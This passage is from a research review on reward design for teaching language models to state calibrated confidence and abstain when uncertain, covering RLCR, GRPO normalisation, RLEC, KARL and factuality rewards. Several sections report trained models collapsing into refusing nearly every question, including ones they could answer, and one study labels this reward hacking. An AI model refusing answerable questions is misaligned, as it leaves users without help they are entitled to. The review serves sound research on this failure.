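|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 points | 50% → 69% |
| OLMo-2-7B, reading | 61.7% → 61.3% | 38 → 9 points | 51% → 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, reading | 62.7% → 61.8% | 36 → 23 points | 53% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 points | 47% → 67% |

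RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each case. After ordinary training, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidences were above 90%. After RLCR they covered the whole range, and answers with higher confidence were more often correct, so the model's low calibration error didn't come just from stating its average accuracy every time. The other two models improved much less on AUROC, and Qwen3-8B also remained substantially miscalibrated.

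The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained Qwen2.5-7B to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. Telling the RLCR model to skip this analysis raised its calibration error only from 3 to 9 points.

RLCR also made the model's confidence more coherent. If a model is asked the same question repeatedly and gives several different answers, at most one can be right, so its confidences in them should add up to no more than 100%. On the reading task, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%.

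On the reading task, the comparison of filters showed that the answer probabilities of the ordinarily trained Qwen2.5-7B separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the RLCR model's stated confidence. So the information was there without the special reward, and RLCR taught the model to put it into words.

The results differed in mathematics, where answer probability was almost useless, at 52%, and a separate classifier that read the solutions reached 78%, well above RLCR's 67%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, before RLCR training, RLCR also reached 78%. The reward alone had apparently not taught the model to use all the available information, and examples of how to look for mistakes helped it do so.

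Uncertainty is unusually easy to detect in the reading task. In a third of the examples, the prompt contained none of the relevant paragraphs, and a model can detect this from the prompt alone. Detecting that it never learned someone's birthday is a different problem, because that depends on the limits of its own memory. Damani and colleagues tested models on questions that must be answered from memory, but did not train them on such questions.

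### Rewards averaged over risk thresholds

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt and deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.

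The model refused more often as training went on, but its refusal rate hardly depended on the stated threshold. It refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to the noise that random thresholds add to training. This was a short preliminary run with one small model, so it doesn't refute the proposal, but it suggests that stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough to teach a model to adjust its caution.

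Wu and colleagues solved this by taking the threshold $t$ out of the prompt. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and a separate rule shows the answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and replaces it with "I don't know" otherwise. The same output can therefore serve users who tolerate guesses and users who want near-certainty. For training, they calculate the reward that this rule would produce at each threshold and average over all thresholds.

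To keep the penalties finite, they rescale the points: a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t - 1$. Answering is still worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A stated confidence of $q$ means answering at every threshold up to $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average reward is

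$$R = (2c-1)\,q + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is exactly the reward of RLCR. Penalising wrong answers and rewarding honest confidence are therefore closely related: the RLCR reward is what a model earns on average when it faces users with every possible tolerance for error.

Wu and colleagues also tried assuming that most users' thresholds are close to 0 or 1, which produces a bounded form of the logarithmic score and punishes confident errors more heavily. This reward doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes, because a more accurate answer never gets a lower reward at any threshold, and therefore never does on average.

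A third way to get a confidence estimate requires no new reward. When the reward depends only on correctness, the PPO value model's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues used this estimate as a baseline.

The researchers trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The table also includes two leading commercial models of 2025, which the researchers prompted, but did not train, to state a confidence. The calibration errors use a smoothed version of the usual measure.

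| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy without abstaining | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training, stated | 29% | 63 points | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B after ordinary PPO, stated | 36% | 56 points | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on the averaged reward, stated | 40% | 18 points | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B after PPO, value model | 39% | 6 points | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated | 54% | 43 points | 70% |
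| GPT-5, stated | 68% | 16 points | 71% |

The averaged reward greatly improved the model's ability to rank its own answers without reducing accuracy. If the model withheld every answer with a confidence below 50%, it would either answer correctly or withhold a wrong answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 39% after ordinary PPO. It would score about 60% by withholding every answer, so the 78% reflects real selectivity.

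The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative than it looks, because the small model had been trained for this task on this kind of problem and GPT-5 had not had the same training. GPT-5 also solved far more of the problems. The figures do show that a model can be good at judging its answers without being especially good at producing them.

The value model ranked answers nearly as well as the trained confidence statements and was better calibrated, which weakens the case for a special reward. A developer who already uses PPO can get a good confidence estimate without changing the reward, at least on familiar tasks, but has to keep the value model and run it alongside the policy. This option isn't available with GRPO, which has no value model.

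### Flagging individual steps

Readers can't locate a problem from a single confidence for a whole solution, so Wu and colleagues trained the model to divide its final solution into steps and attach a confidence and a short explanation to each. The user interface would highlight every step whose confidence is below the user's threshold, rather than delete it, because deleting steps would make the rest hard to follow.

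The training data contain the correct final answer but no labels for the steps, so Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number and applied the averaged reward to that. They tried multiplying the confidences, which treats the steps as independent and assumes all of them must be right. Ten steps at 80% then give $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. That may be a reasonable estimate for the whole solution, but no single step stands out as doubtful. They also tried taking the lowest confidence. The model can then reach 11% only by giving that value to at least one step, which encourages it to pick out the step most likely to be wrong.

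GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. Before training, the model's step confidences had an AUROC of 62%. Training raised this to 74% with multiplication and 79% with the minimum, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calibration error fell from 46 points to 31 and 26 respectively. Gemini's was only 13, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to its accuracy, which was 89% across steps and hardly varied with its stated confidence. The highlights can therefore help a reader decide which steps to check first, but their confidence numbers are still far from reliable probabilities.

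The value model could not identify where a solution first went wrong. It predicts whether the final answer will be right, not whether the current step is, so its estimate fell when the solution reached a contradiction rather than at the earlier mistake that caused it.

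## Whether penalising errors teaches selective abstention or blanket refusal

The reward determines which behaviour scores best, but training may not produce that behaviour. Training adjusts the model in small steps, using the answers it happens to sample, and sometimes the model ends up refusing every question, including those it could answer. Researchers have obtained both selective abstention and blanket refusal with nearly identical rewards.

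### Selective abstention on CRAG

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG with GRPO and compared their ternary reward with a binary one that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers on CRAG's test questions, with and without documents from a search.

| Model and setting | Binary reward: correct / wrong | Ternary reward: correct / wrong | Wrong answers removed per correct answer lost |
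|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 53.7 / 45.3 | 50.4 / 17.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 35.3 / 64.5 | 24.9 / 8.7 | 5.4 |

When Llama was given documents, the ternary reward removed 20.1 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 3.7 correct ones. That is a good exchange unless a correct answer is worth more than five times as much as avoiding a wrong one. The model was clearly selective about the 24% of questions it abstained on, because abstaining on a random 24% would have lost about 14 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided only 9 or 10 wrong ones.

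On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the binary model got nearly all of them wrong. A model that refused everything would have looked even better on this subset. Questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, are a better test of over-caution because a guess often succeeds. On these, training cut Llama's wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5% but raised its abstentions only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the improvement came from additional correct answers.

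The result holds with other graders and model sizes. Two other language models judged the test answers and put Llama's error rate at 20.2% and 18.2%, close to the original 19.4%. Errors also fell in models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tried a more elaborate reward, which gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 earlier attempts. It did slightly worse, with errors rising to 21.9% and correct answers falling to 54.6%.

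### When refusing everything earns the most reward

The same method led to almost blanket refusal when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with string matching. String matching accepts an answer only if its text matches the reference, so it rejected many correct answers that were worded differently. The trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right, and it abstained on the rest.

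In this case, training did produce the behaviour that the reward favours. If the model's chance of being right is $p$ and the grader accepts a share $s$ of correct answers, an answer earns a point with probability $ps$. Under the ternary reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if $ps$ is above 50%. If the grader accepts only 40% of correct answers, the model maximises its expected reward by withholding even an answer that is certain to be right.

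Even with a perfect grader, refusal can be the best policy if the model is usually wrong and can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They fixed the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Before training, when neither model could abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B answered 68%.

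| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold passed its overall accuracy of 47%, as expected of a model that barely distinguishes one question from another. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, and the model never came close to refusing every question. Granite was still somewhat selective at a reward of zero, where about 70% of the answers it still gave were right. These figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions, but they suggest that a developer can't copy an abstention reward from one model to another.

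### How training can collapse although answering would pay

A more serious failure occurs when a model learns to refuse questions it would earn points for answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen and explains why the KL penalty doesn't prevent it.

In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer. It answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $m$ be the average number of points that answering earns on this question, which is negative if the model is too likely to be wrong. Training changes $v$ in proportion to

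$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the score before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. In the last bracket, $m$ is the effect of the reward and $-\beta(v-v_0)$ is the pull back towards the starting point. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.00002 when it answers once in 50,000 attempts.

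The reward's effect fades because a model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence that answering would earn a higher reward. The KL penalty's effect fades because it is averaged over the policy's own outputs, which are now nearly all refusals. If the original model refused 12% of the time, refusing every time incurs a penalty of only $\beta \ln(1/0.12)$, or about 0.02 points when $\beta$ is 0.01. The policy can therefore reach blanket refusal with little penalty, and then almost nothing moves it back toward answering.

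This alone would not silence a model on easy questions, because there $m$ is positive and training makes answering more likely. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for a general collapse:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal that all questions share, so pressure to refuse hard questions also makes the model refuse easy ones.
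- The model itself chooses whether to answer during training, instead of always answering and leaving a separate rule to withhold answers later.

In the models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. In one simulation, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. On average, answering gains 0.45 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. With a good but imperfect signal of which questions are easy, the best policy answers 47% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. Its average reward rose towards zero throughout training, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen steady improvement. When the penalty is 1 point, answering everything gains an average of 0.1 points per question,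 and the collapse did not occur.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. They restricted the first token to two choices, answer or refuse, so that they could read the model's exact probability of answering. On 500 easy questions outside the training data, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model still had the knowledge to answer most of these questions, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

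Che and colleagues isolated the cause of the collapse with a control run that removed the reward's effect on the hard questions and left everything else the same, including the KL penalty and the random choices. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. Both the collapse and the control result appeared in all three repetitions. The training algorithm subtracts an average reward but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation can't have caused this collapse.

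A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did eventually recover. Its answer probability collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median answer probability on easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean was 0.65, so the model still refused some of them. The theory predicts that recovery is possible but very slow, and few developers would continue a run for thousands of steps after the model had stopped answering.

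As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model always answer and report its confidence during training, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use it. Their reward is close to RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight of the confidence penalty. Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct earns $p^2$ on average. This reward hardly changes when $p$ is close to zero, so it gives the model little incentive to improve on questions that it nearly always fails. The extra weight adds $p$ to the reward and restores the incentive. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations with a linear probe, so the experiment does not show that the model could state it in words.

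Che and colleagues see no contradiction with the success on CRAG. They suggest that retrieved documents or well-chosen questions may have made answering every question gain points overall, so the first condition did not hold. This explanation fits Llama with documents, which already gave more correct answers than wrong ones before training, but not Qwen without documents. Even after binary training, Qwen was right on only 35% of the questions, so answering them all lost points. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, the first condition did hold, yet Wei and colleagues still trained a model that answered 25% of questions correctly and 9% wrongly. Refusals in ordinary sentences may behave differently from a choice between two tokens, but Che and colleagues did not test such refusals.

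### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation creates another problem. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show what it does when a group contains only two different rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the answers earns the higher reward, the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

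The rewards no longer appear in the formula. The table shows a group of eight responses with two abstentions and six wrong answers, where abstaining earns zero.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantages with division: abstaining / wrong | Advantages without division: abstaining / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.43 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
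| 9 | −6.75 | 3.90 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +6.75 / −2.25 |
| 99 | −74.25 | 42.87 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +74.25 / −24.75 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 99 changes nothing in this group. The penalty's size still matters in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

Che and colleagues analyse a model that rarely answers. Most groups then contain at most one answer, and after normalisation a lone answer in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Answering therefore has a positive expected advantage whenever the model is right more than half the time, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so GRPO trains the model to answer questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success that it should decline. The ternary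 reward already has a threshold of 50%, which is the other reason Che and colleagues give for its success.

The same calculation can make a model far too cautious even when the reward for abstaining is small. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0. The model learned to answer 49% of the questions correctly when abstaining also earned 0, but it refused 99.9% of the questions when abstaining earned 0.05 points.

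The researchers call this reward hacking, but the agent received about a tenth of the reward for refusing that it could have received for searching and answering. A reward of 0.05 favours abstaining only on questions with less than a 5% chance of success. A likely cause is that rewards were normalised within each group. Early in training, many groups probably contained only failed searches and refusals, and in such a group a reward of 0.05 produces the same advantages as a reward of 1. Refusing is also much easier to learn than a sequence of useful searches. The collapse disappeared when the agent first learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger model. Even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, it then refused only 24% of the questions.

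GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, its variant Dr. GRPO skips the division, and another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which the standard deviation is zero because every answer earned the same reward (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Discarding those groups does not prevent the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. They show that doing so leaves the average push towards refusal unchanged for a given number of sampled answers.

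Normalisation also distorts stated probabilities. In *AlphaBet* (2026), researchers trained a model to forecast events, first using the Brier score and then the logarithmic score, each with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The division made the forecasts progressively worse on both scores, mainly because the probabilities became too extreme. The model's top choice was right about as often as before.

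### Training for different penalties

Developers who want different levels of caution can train a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li did this in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) because stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on existing models. They told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer but could abstain. On school mathematics problems, most models abstained less than 1% of the time at every penalty.

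In one experiment, copies of Qwen3-1.7B were trained with Dr. GRPO on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to distinguish between them.

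A penalty of 10 almost caused a collapse into blanket refusal. By step 80 the model was refusing 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300 it was refusing only 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the harder ones. A penalty of 20 ended in complete refusal, even though a better policy was available: the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even with a penalty of 20 per error. Skipping GRPO's division evidently doesn't prevent very large penalties from causing complete refusal.

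Even a mild penalty made the model abstain more often than it needed to. When the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again, up to 64 times in total. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four in five of the answers gained this way were right, well above the 50% at which answering and abstaining score equally. Some abstentions therefore came from an unlucky line of reasoning on puzzles the model could solve.

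The trade-off was less favourable on harder competition-style mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about 5 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost 1 correct one. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and lost about 26 correct answers per 100. The penalty of 10 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does several times as much harm as a correct one does good.

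Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on all the penalties, with the current penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the smallest and largest penalty, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the combined model, which suggests that the changes in penalty had mostly acted as noise in training. Random thresholds failed in a similar way in the experiment on mathematics problems described earlier. Mohamadi and colleagues regard training a single adjustable model as an unsolved problem.

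He and colleagues solved much of this problem in October 2026 with RLEC. The user states a target $t$ in the prompt, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. RLEC first stops dividing by the standard deviation, so a higher target again produces larger advantages.

This exposes a difficulty that the division had concealed. The penalty rises from 9 at a target of 0.9 to 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with high targets can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies every reward by $(1-t)^b$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering then earns on average

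$$(1-t)^{\,b-1}\,(p-t),$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$, whatever the value of $b$. With $b = 0$ the rewards are unchanged. With $b = 1$, a target of 0.9 gives +0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, so no penalty exceeds 1. He and colleagues raise $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The model learns from strong differences between targets at first and from more stable rewards later.

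They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested it on eight benchmarks.

| Target in the prompt | Abstentions | Share correct among answers given | Approximate correct / wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 68% | 55 / 26 |
| 0.9 | 49% | 81% | 41 / 10 |

The model responds to the target, but at a target of 0.9 its accuracy was still 9 points below what the user had requested, with the largest gaps on tests of factual recall. A larger model with 30 billion parameters came much closer, falling only 0.1 points short on average across ten targets and all test questions. Training did not noticeably reduce either model's ability to answer. When told to answer everything, the smaller model was right on 57.4% of the questions, against 58.2% after ordinary training with a reward for correctness.

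Further runs support the explanation. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation, the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the target. The same happened when they kept $b$ at 1 throughout, so removing the division alone is not enough. With $b$ fixed at 0, the abstention rate changed with the target but fluctuated sharply.

RLEC also avoided the collapse that Che and colleagues warn about, although its model chooses during training whether to answer. This is possibly because it trained on a mixture of targets. The average target was about 0.4, so by the end of training, when $b$ is close to 1, any model that is right more than 40% of the time earns points by answering everything, and the first condition for collapse does not hold.

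Another way to vary caution is to train a model with RLCR and use an external rule to withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the target. At 4 billion parameters, this approach scored slightly higher than RLEC on correct answers minus penalties, but RLEC's accuracy stayed closer to the targets. At 30 billion, RLEC did better on both measures. RLEC also allowed finer control, because the RLCR model's stated confidence came only in steps of 0.1.

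### Adjusting the reward to each question

Other methods try to avoid excessive caution by making the value of abstaining depend on how well the model does on each question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first retested the ternary reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the models had to answer from memory. The table compares it with a binary reward and with their own method, KARL. The last column shows correct answers minus wrong ones.

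| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

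For Llama, the ternary reward removed only 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one it lost, compared with 5.4 on CRAG with documents. Qwen refused five questions in six. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "abstention trap". Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions, and in all of those groups abstaining has the higher advantage. In one run, with 64 questions per training step, abstention reached 100%. Every response then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. The refusals here were ordinary text, so the collapse is not limited to the two-token choice in Che and colleagues' experiment.

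KARL changes the reward according to whether the group contains a correct answer. If it does, a correct answer earns +1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If it doesn't, abstaining earns +1 and an error earns −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions instead use a binary reward that gives zero for both errors and abstentions, so groups without a correct answer don't push the model towards refusal. The second stage uses KARL's own reward for every question.

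The first training stage must leave some abstentions for the second to reinforce. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with open-ended mathematics, where Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems before reinforcement learning and on none afterwards. They solved it by training Granite to imitate "I don't know" responses before reinforcement learning, as Goldberg had suggested.

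Whether KARL outperforms the ternary reward depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a one-point penalty, KARL scores higher than the ternary reward for Llama but lower for Qwen. KARL's reward discourages abstaining whenever at least one answer in the group is right. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight independent attempts will be right, so KARL often pushes the model to answer questions that it usually gets wrong. This recovers correct answers that would be lost by abstaining, but it also explains why both models made more errors than under the ternary reward.

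TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, makes a smaller change. It keeps the ternary reward and GRPO's normalisation, then adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, $\hat{p}$ is 25%, so TIAR raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.38 to 0.88 and leaves the correct answer's advantage at 1.89. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 would change the group's average and standard deviation, which would lower the correct answer's advantage to 1.26.

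This adjustment discourages abstention on questions that the model usually gets right. But in a group with no correct answers, it adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining, and Gao and colleagues blame such groups for the abstention trap. Pan and colleagues did not report such a collapse, but they trained for only 20 steps. TIAR abstained more accurately than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which could easily be chance in a single run.

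Before training a search agent to abstain, Zhang, Fan and colleagues measure how often an agent that never abstains answers each training question correctly. They then set the reward for abstaining on each question, making it larger where the success rate is lower. A "courage" setting keeps these rewards small. At the value that worked best, the reward for abstaining is about 0.13 points on a question the agent gets right half the time, and about 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. If the agent refuses more often than these success rates justify, the reward for abstaining falls for the whole batch of questions.

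When the agent had first been trained to search by imitating examples, this method reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 28%, while correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining produced nearly the same error rate but only 48.8% correct answers. Without imitation training, the method still avoided the near-total refusal that a fixed reward had caused. The agent refused 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly, slightly below the 49% it answered correctly with no reward for abstaining.

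## Whether a reward can check the facts in long answers

The rewards described so far treat each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. But a biography can contain 30 claims, some true and some false, and there is usually no reference answer to compare it with. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes to check one biography, which is far too slow for reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore automate the checking, but they disagree about whether the automated scores are good enough to train on.

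### Splitting an answer into claims

Most automatic checkers use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, each containing a single piece of information. Another model compares each claim with passages from a source. The score is usually the share of claims that the source supports. FActScore (2023) checks biographies against Wikipedia. VeriScore (2024) uses web search to cover more subjects and skips statements that nobody could verify.

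*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-sentence biography of Alan Turing. According to the biography, Turing was an American computer scientist, a logician and the father of artificial intelligence, who was born in 1911 and died in New York in 1954. Two reference passages describe him as an English mathematician, computer scientist and cryptanalyst who lived from 1912 to 1954 and whom many consider the father of artificial intelligence.

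| Claim | Reference passages | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1911 | Contradict it | No |
| Died in 1954 | Support it | Yes |
| Died in New York | Don't mention it | No |
| American | Contradict it | No |
| Computer scientist | Support it | Yes |
| Logician | Don't mention it | Yes |
| Father of artificial intelligence | Support it | Yes, by common description |

Four of the seven claims are true, or 57%. A checker that counts only supported claims gives a score of 43%, because it leaves out the true claim that Turing was a logician. One that counts every claim the passages don't contradict gives 71%, because it includes the false claim about New York. A reward that requires every claim to be true gives zero. Better passages would settle both doubtful claims, so the score depends on the search as well as on the answer.

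Tian and colleagues also tried a method that needs no source. It turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Alan Turing born?", and has a model answer it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the most common answer, so if 14 answers give 1912 and six give 1911, the score is 70%. A variant adds the squares of the shares, which here gives $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Neither score depends on which year the biography gave. The method therefore favours biographies that stick to questions the model answers consistently, but like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

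### Training on ranked answers

Tian and colleagues used both kinds of score to build training pairs for DPO. Llama models with 7 billion parameters wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 people, which gives 45 pairs per person. In each pair, the biography with the higher score became the preferred one. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions, then tested the trained models on other people and conditions. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Llama 2.

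| Model | Biographies: correct / wrong | Share not correct | Medical answers: correct / wrong | Share not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37% |
| Llama-2-Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 21.4 / 6.3 | 23% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38% |
| DPO on Wikipedia scores | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19% |
| DPO on self-consistency scores | 11.7 / 3.5 | 22% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29% |
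| Llama-2-Chat, then DPO on Wikipedia scores | 20.0 / 4.4 | 18% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 33% |

Tian and colleagues report that DPO on Wikipedia scores gave an error rate 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. Reductions calculated from the error shares in their table are 47% and 50%. These figures compare a model specialised in one task with a general assistant. When they applied DPO to Llama-2-Chat itself, its error share fell by only 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. Style also worsened somewhat as accuracy improved. GPT-4 judged the model trained on Wikipedia scores more fluent than the fine-tuned model in only 33% of comparisons.

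*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary alignment often makes models state more falsehoods, partly because fine-tuning uses text unfamiliar to the model. For questions that ask for facts, FLAME therefore fine-tunes the model on its own answers instead of human-written ones. It then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by the share of their claims that are supported. For other requests, it keeps the human-written answers and ranks pairs by how well they follow the instruction.

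Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the 70-billion-parameter FLAME model. Its FActScore on biographies was 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. However, a language model preferred its answers to those of an ordinarily aligned model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues therefore reproduced the improvement in accuracy, but not the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness. They had to replace unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain part of the difference.

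### Reward models that hallucinate

Developers can check a limited number of answers and train a reward model to score the rest. The reward model is itself a language model, and it may lack the facts it needs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Their reward was +2 for each correct claim and −3 for each wrong one, so a claim is worth including if its chance of being right is above 60%. When the reward model mistakes a true claim for a false one, the policy learns to leave out something useful. Kang and colleagues expected overestimates, where the reward model mistakes a false claim for a true one, to do more harm because the policy then learns to invent more.

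One study found that a reward model scoring an answer on an unfamiliar subject defaults to the scores that unfamiliar examples had in its training data. One of the study's reward models, built from Llama 2 7B, was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5. Those answers can contain true claims that Llama cannot verify, and the reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects.

The "conservative" reward model learned from Llama's own answers instead. Llama's answers about unfamiliar material are mostly wrong, so this reward model learned to give such material low scores. The table shows the share of true claims after training with PPO.

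| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

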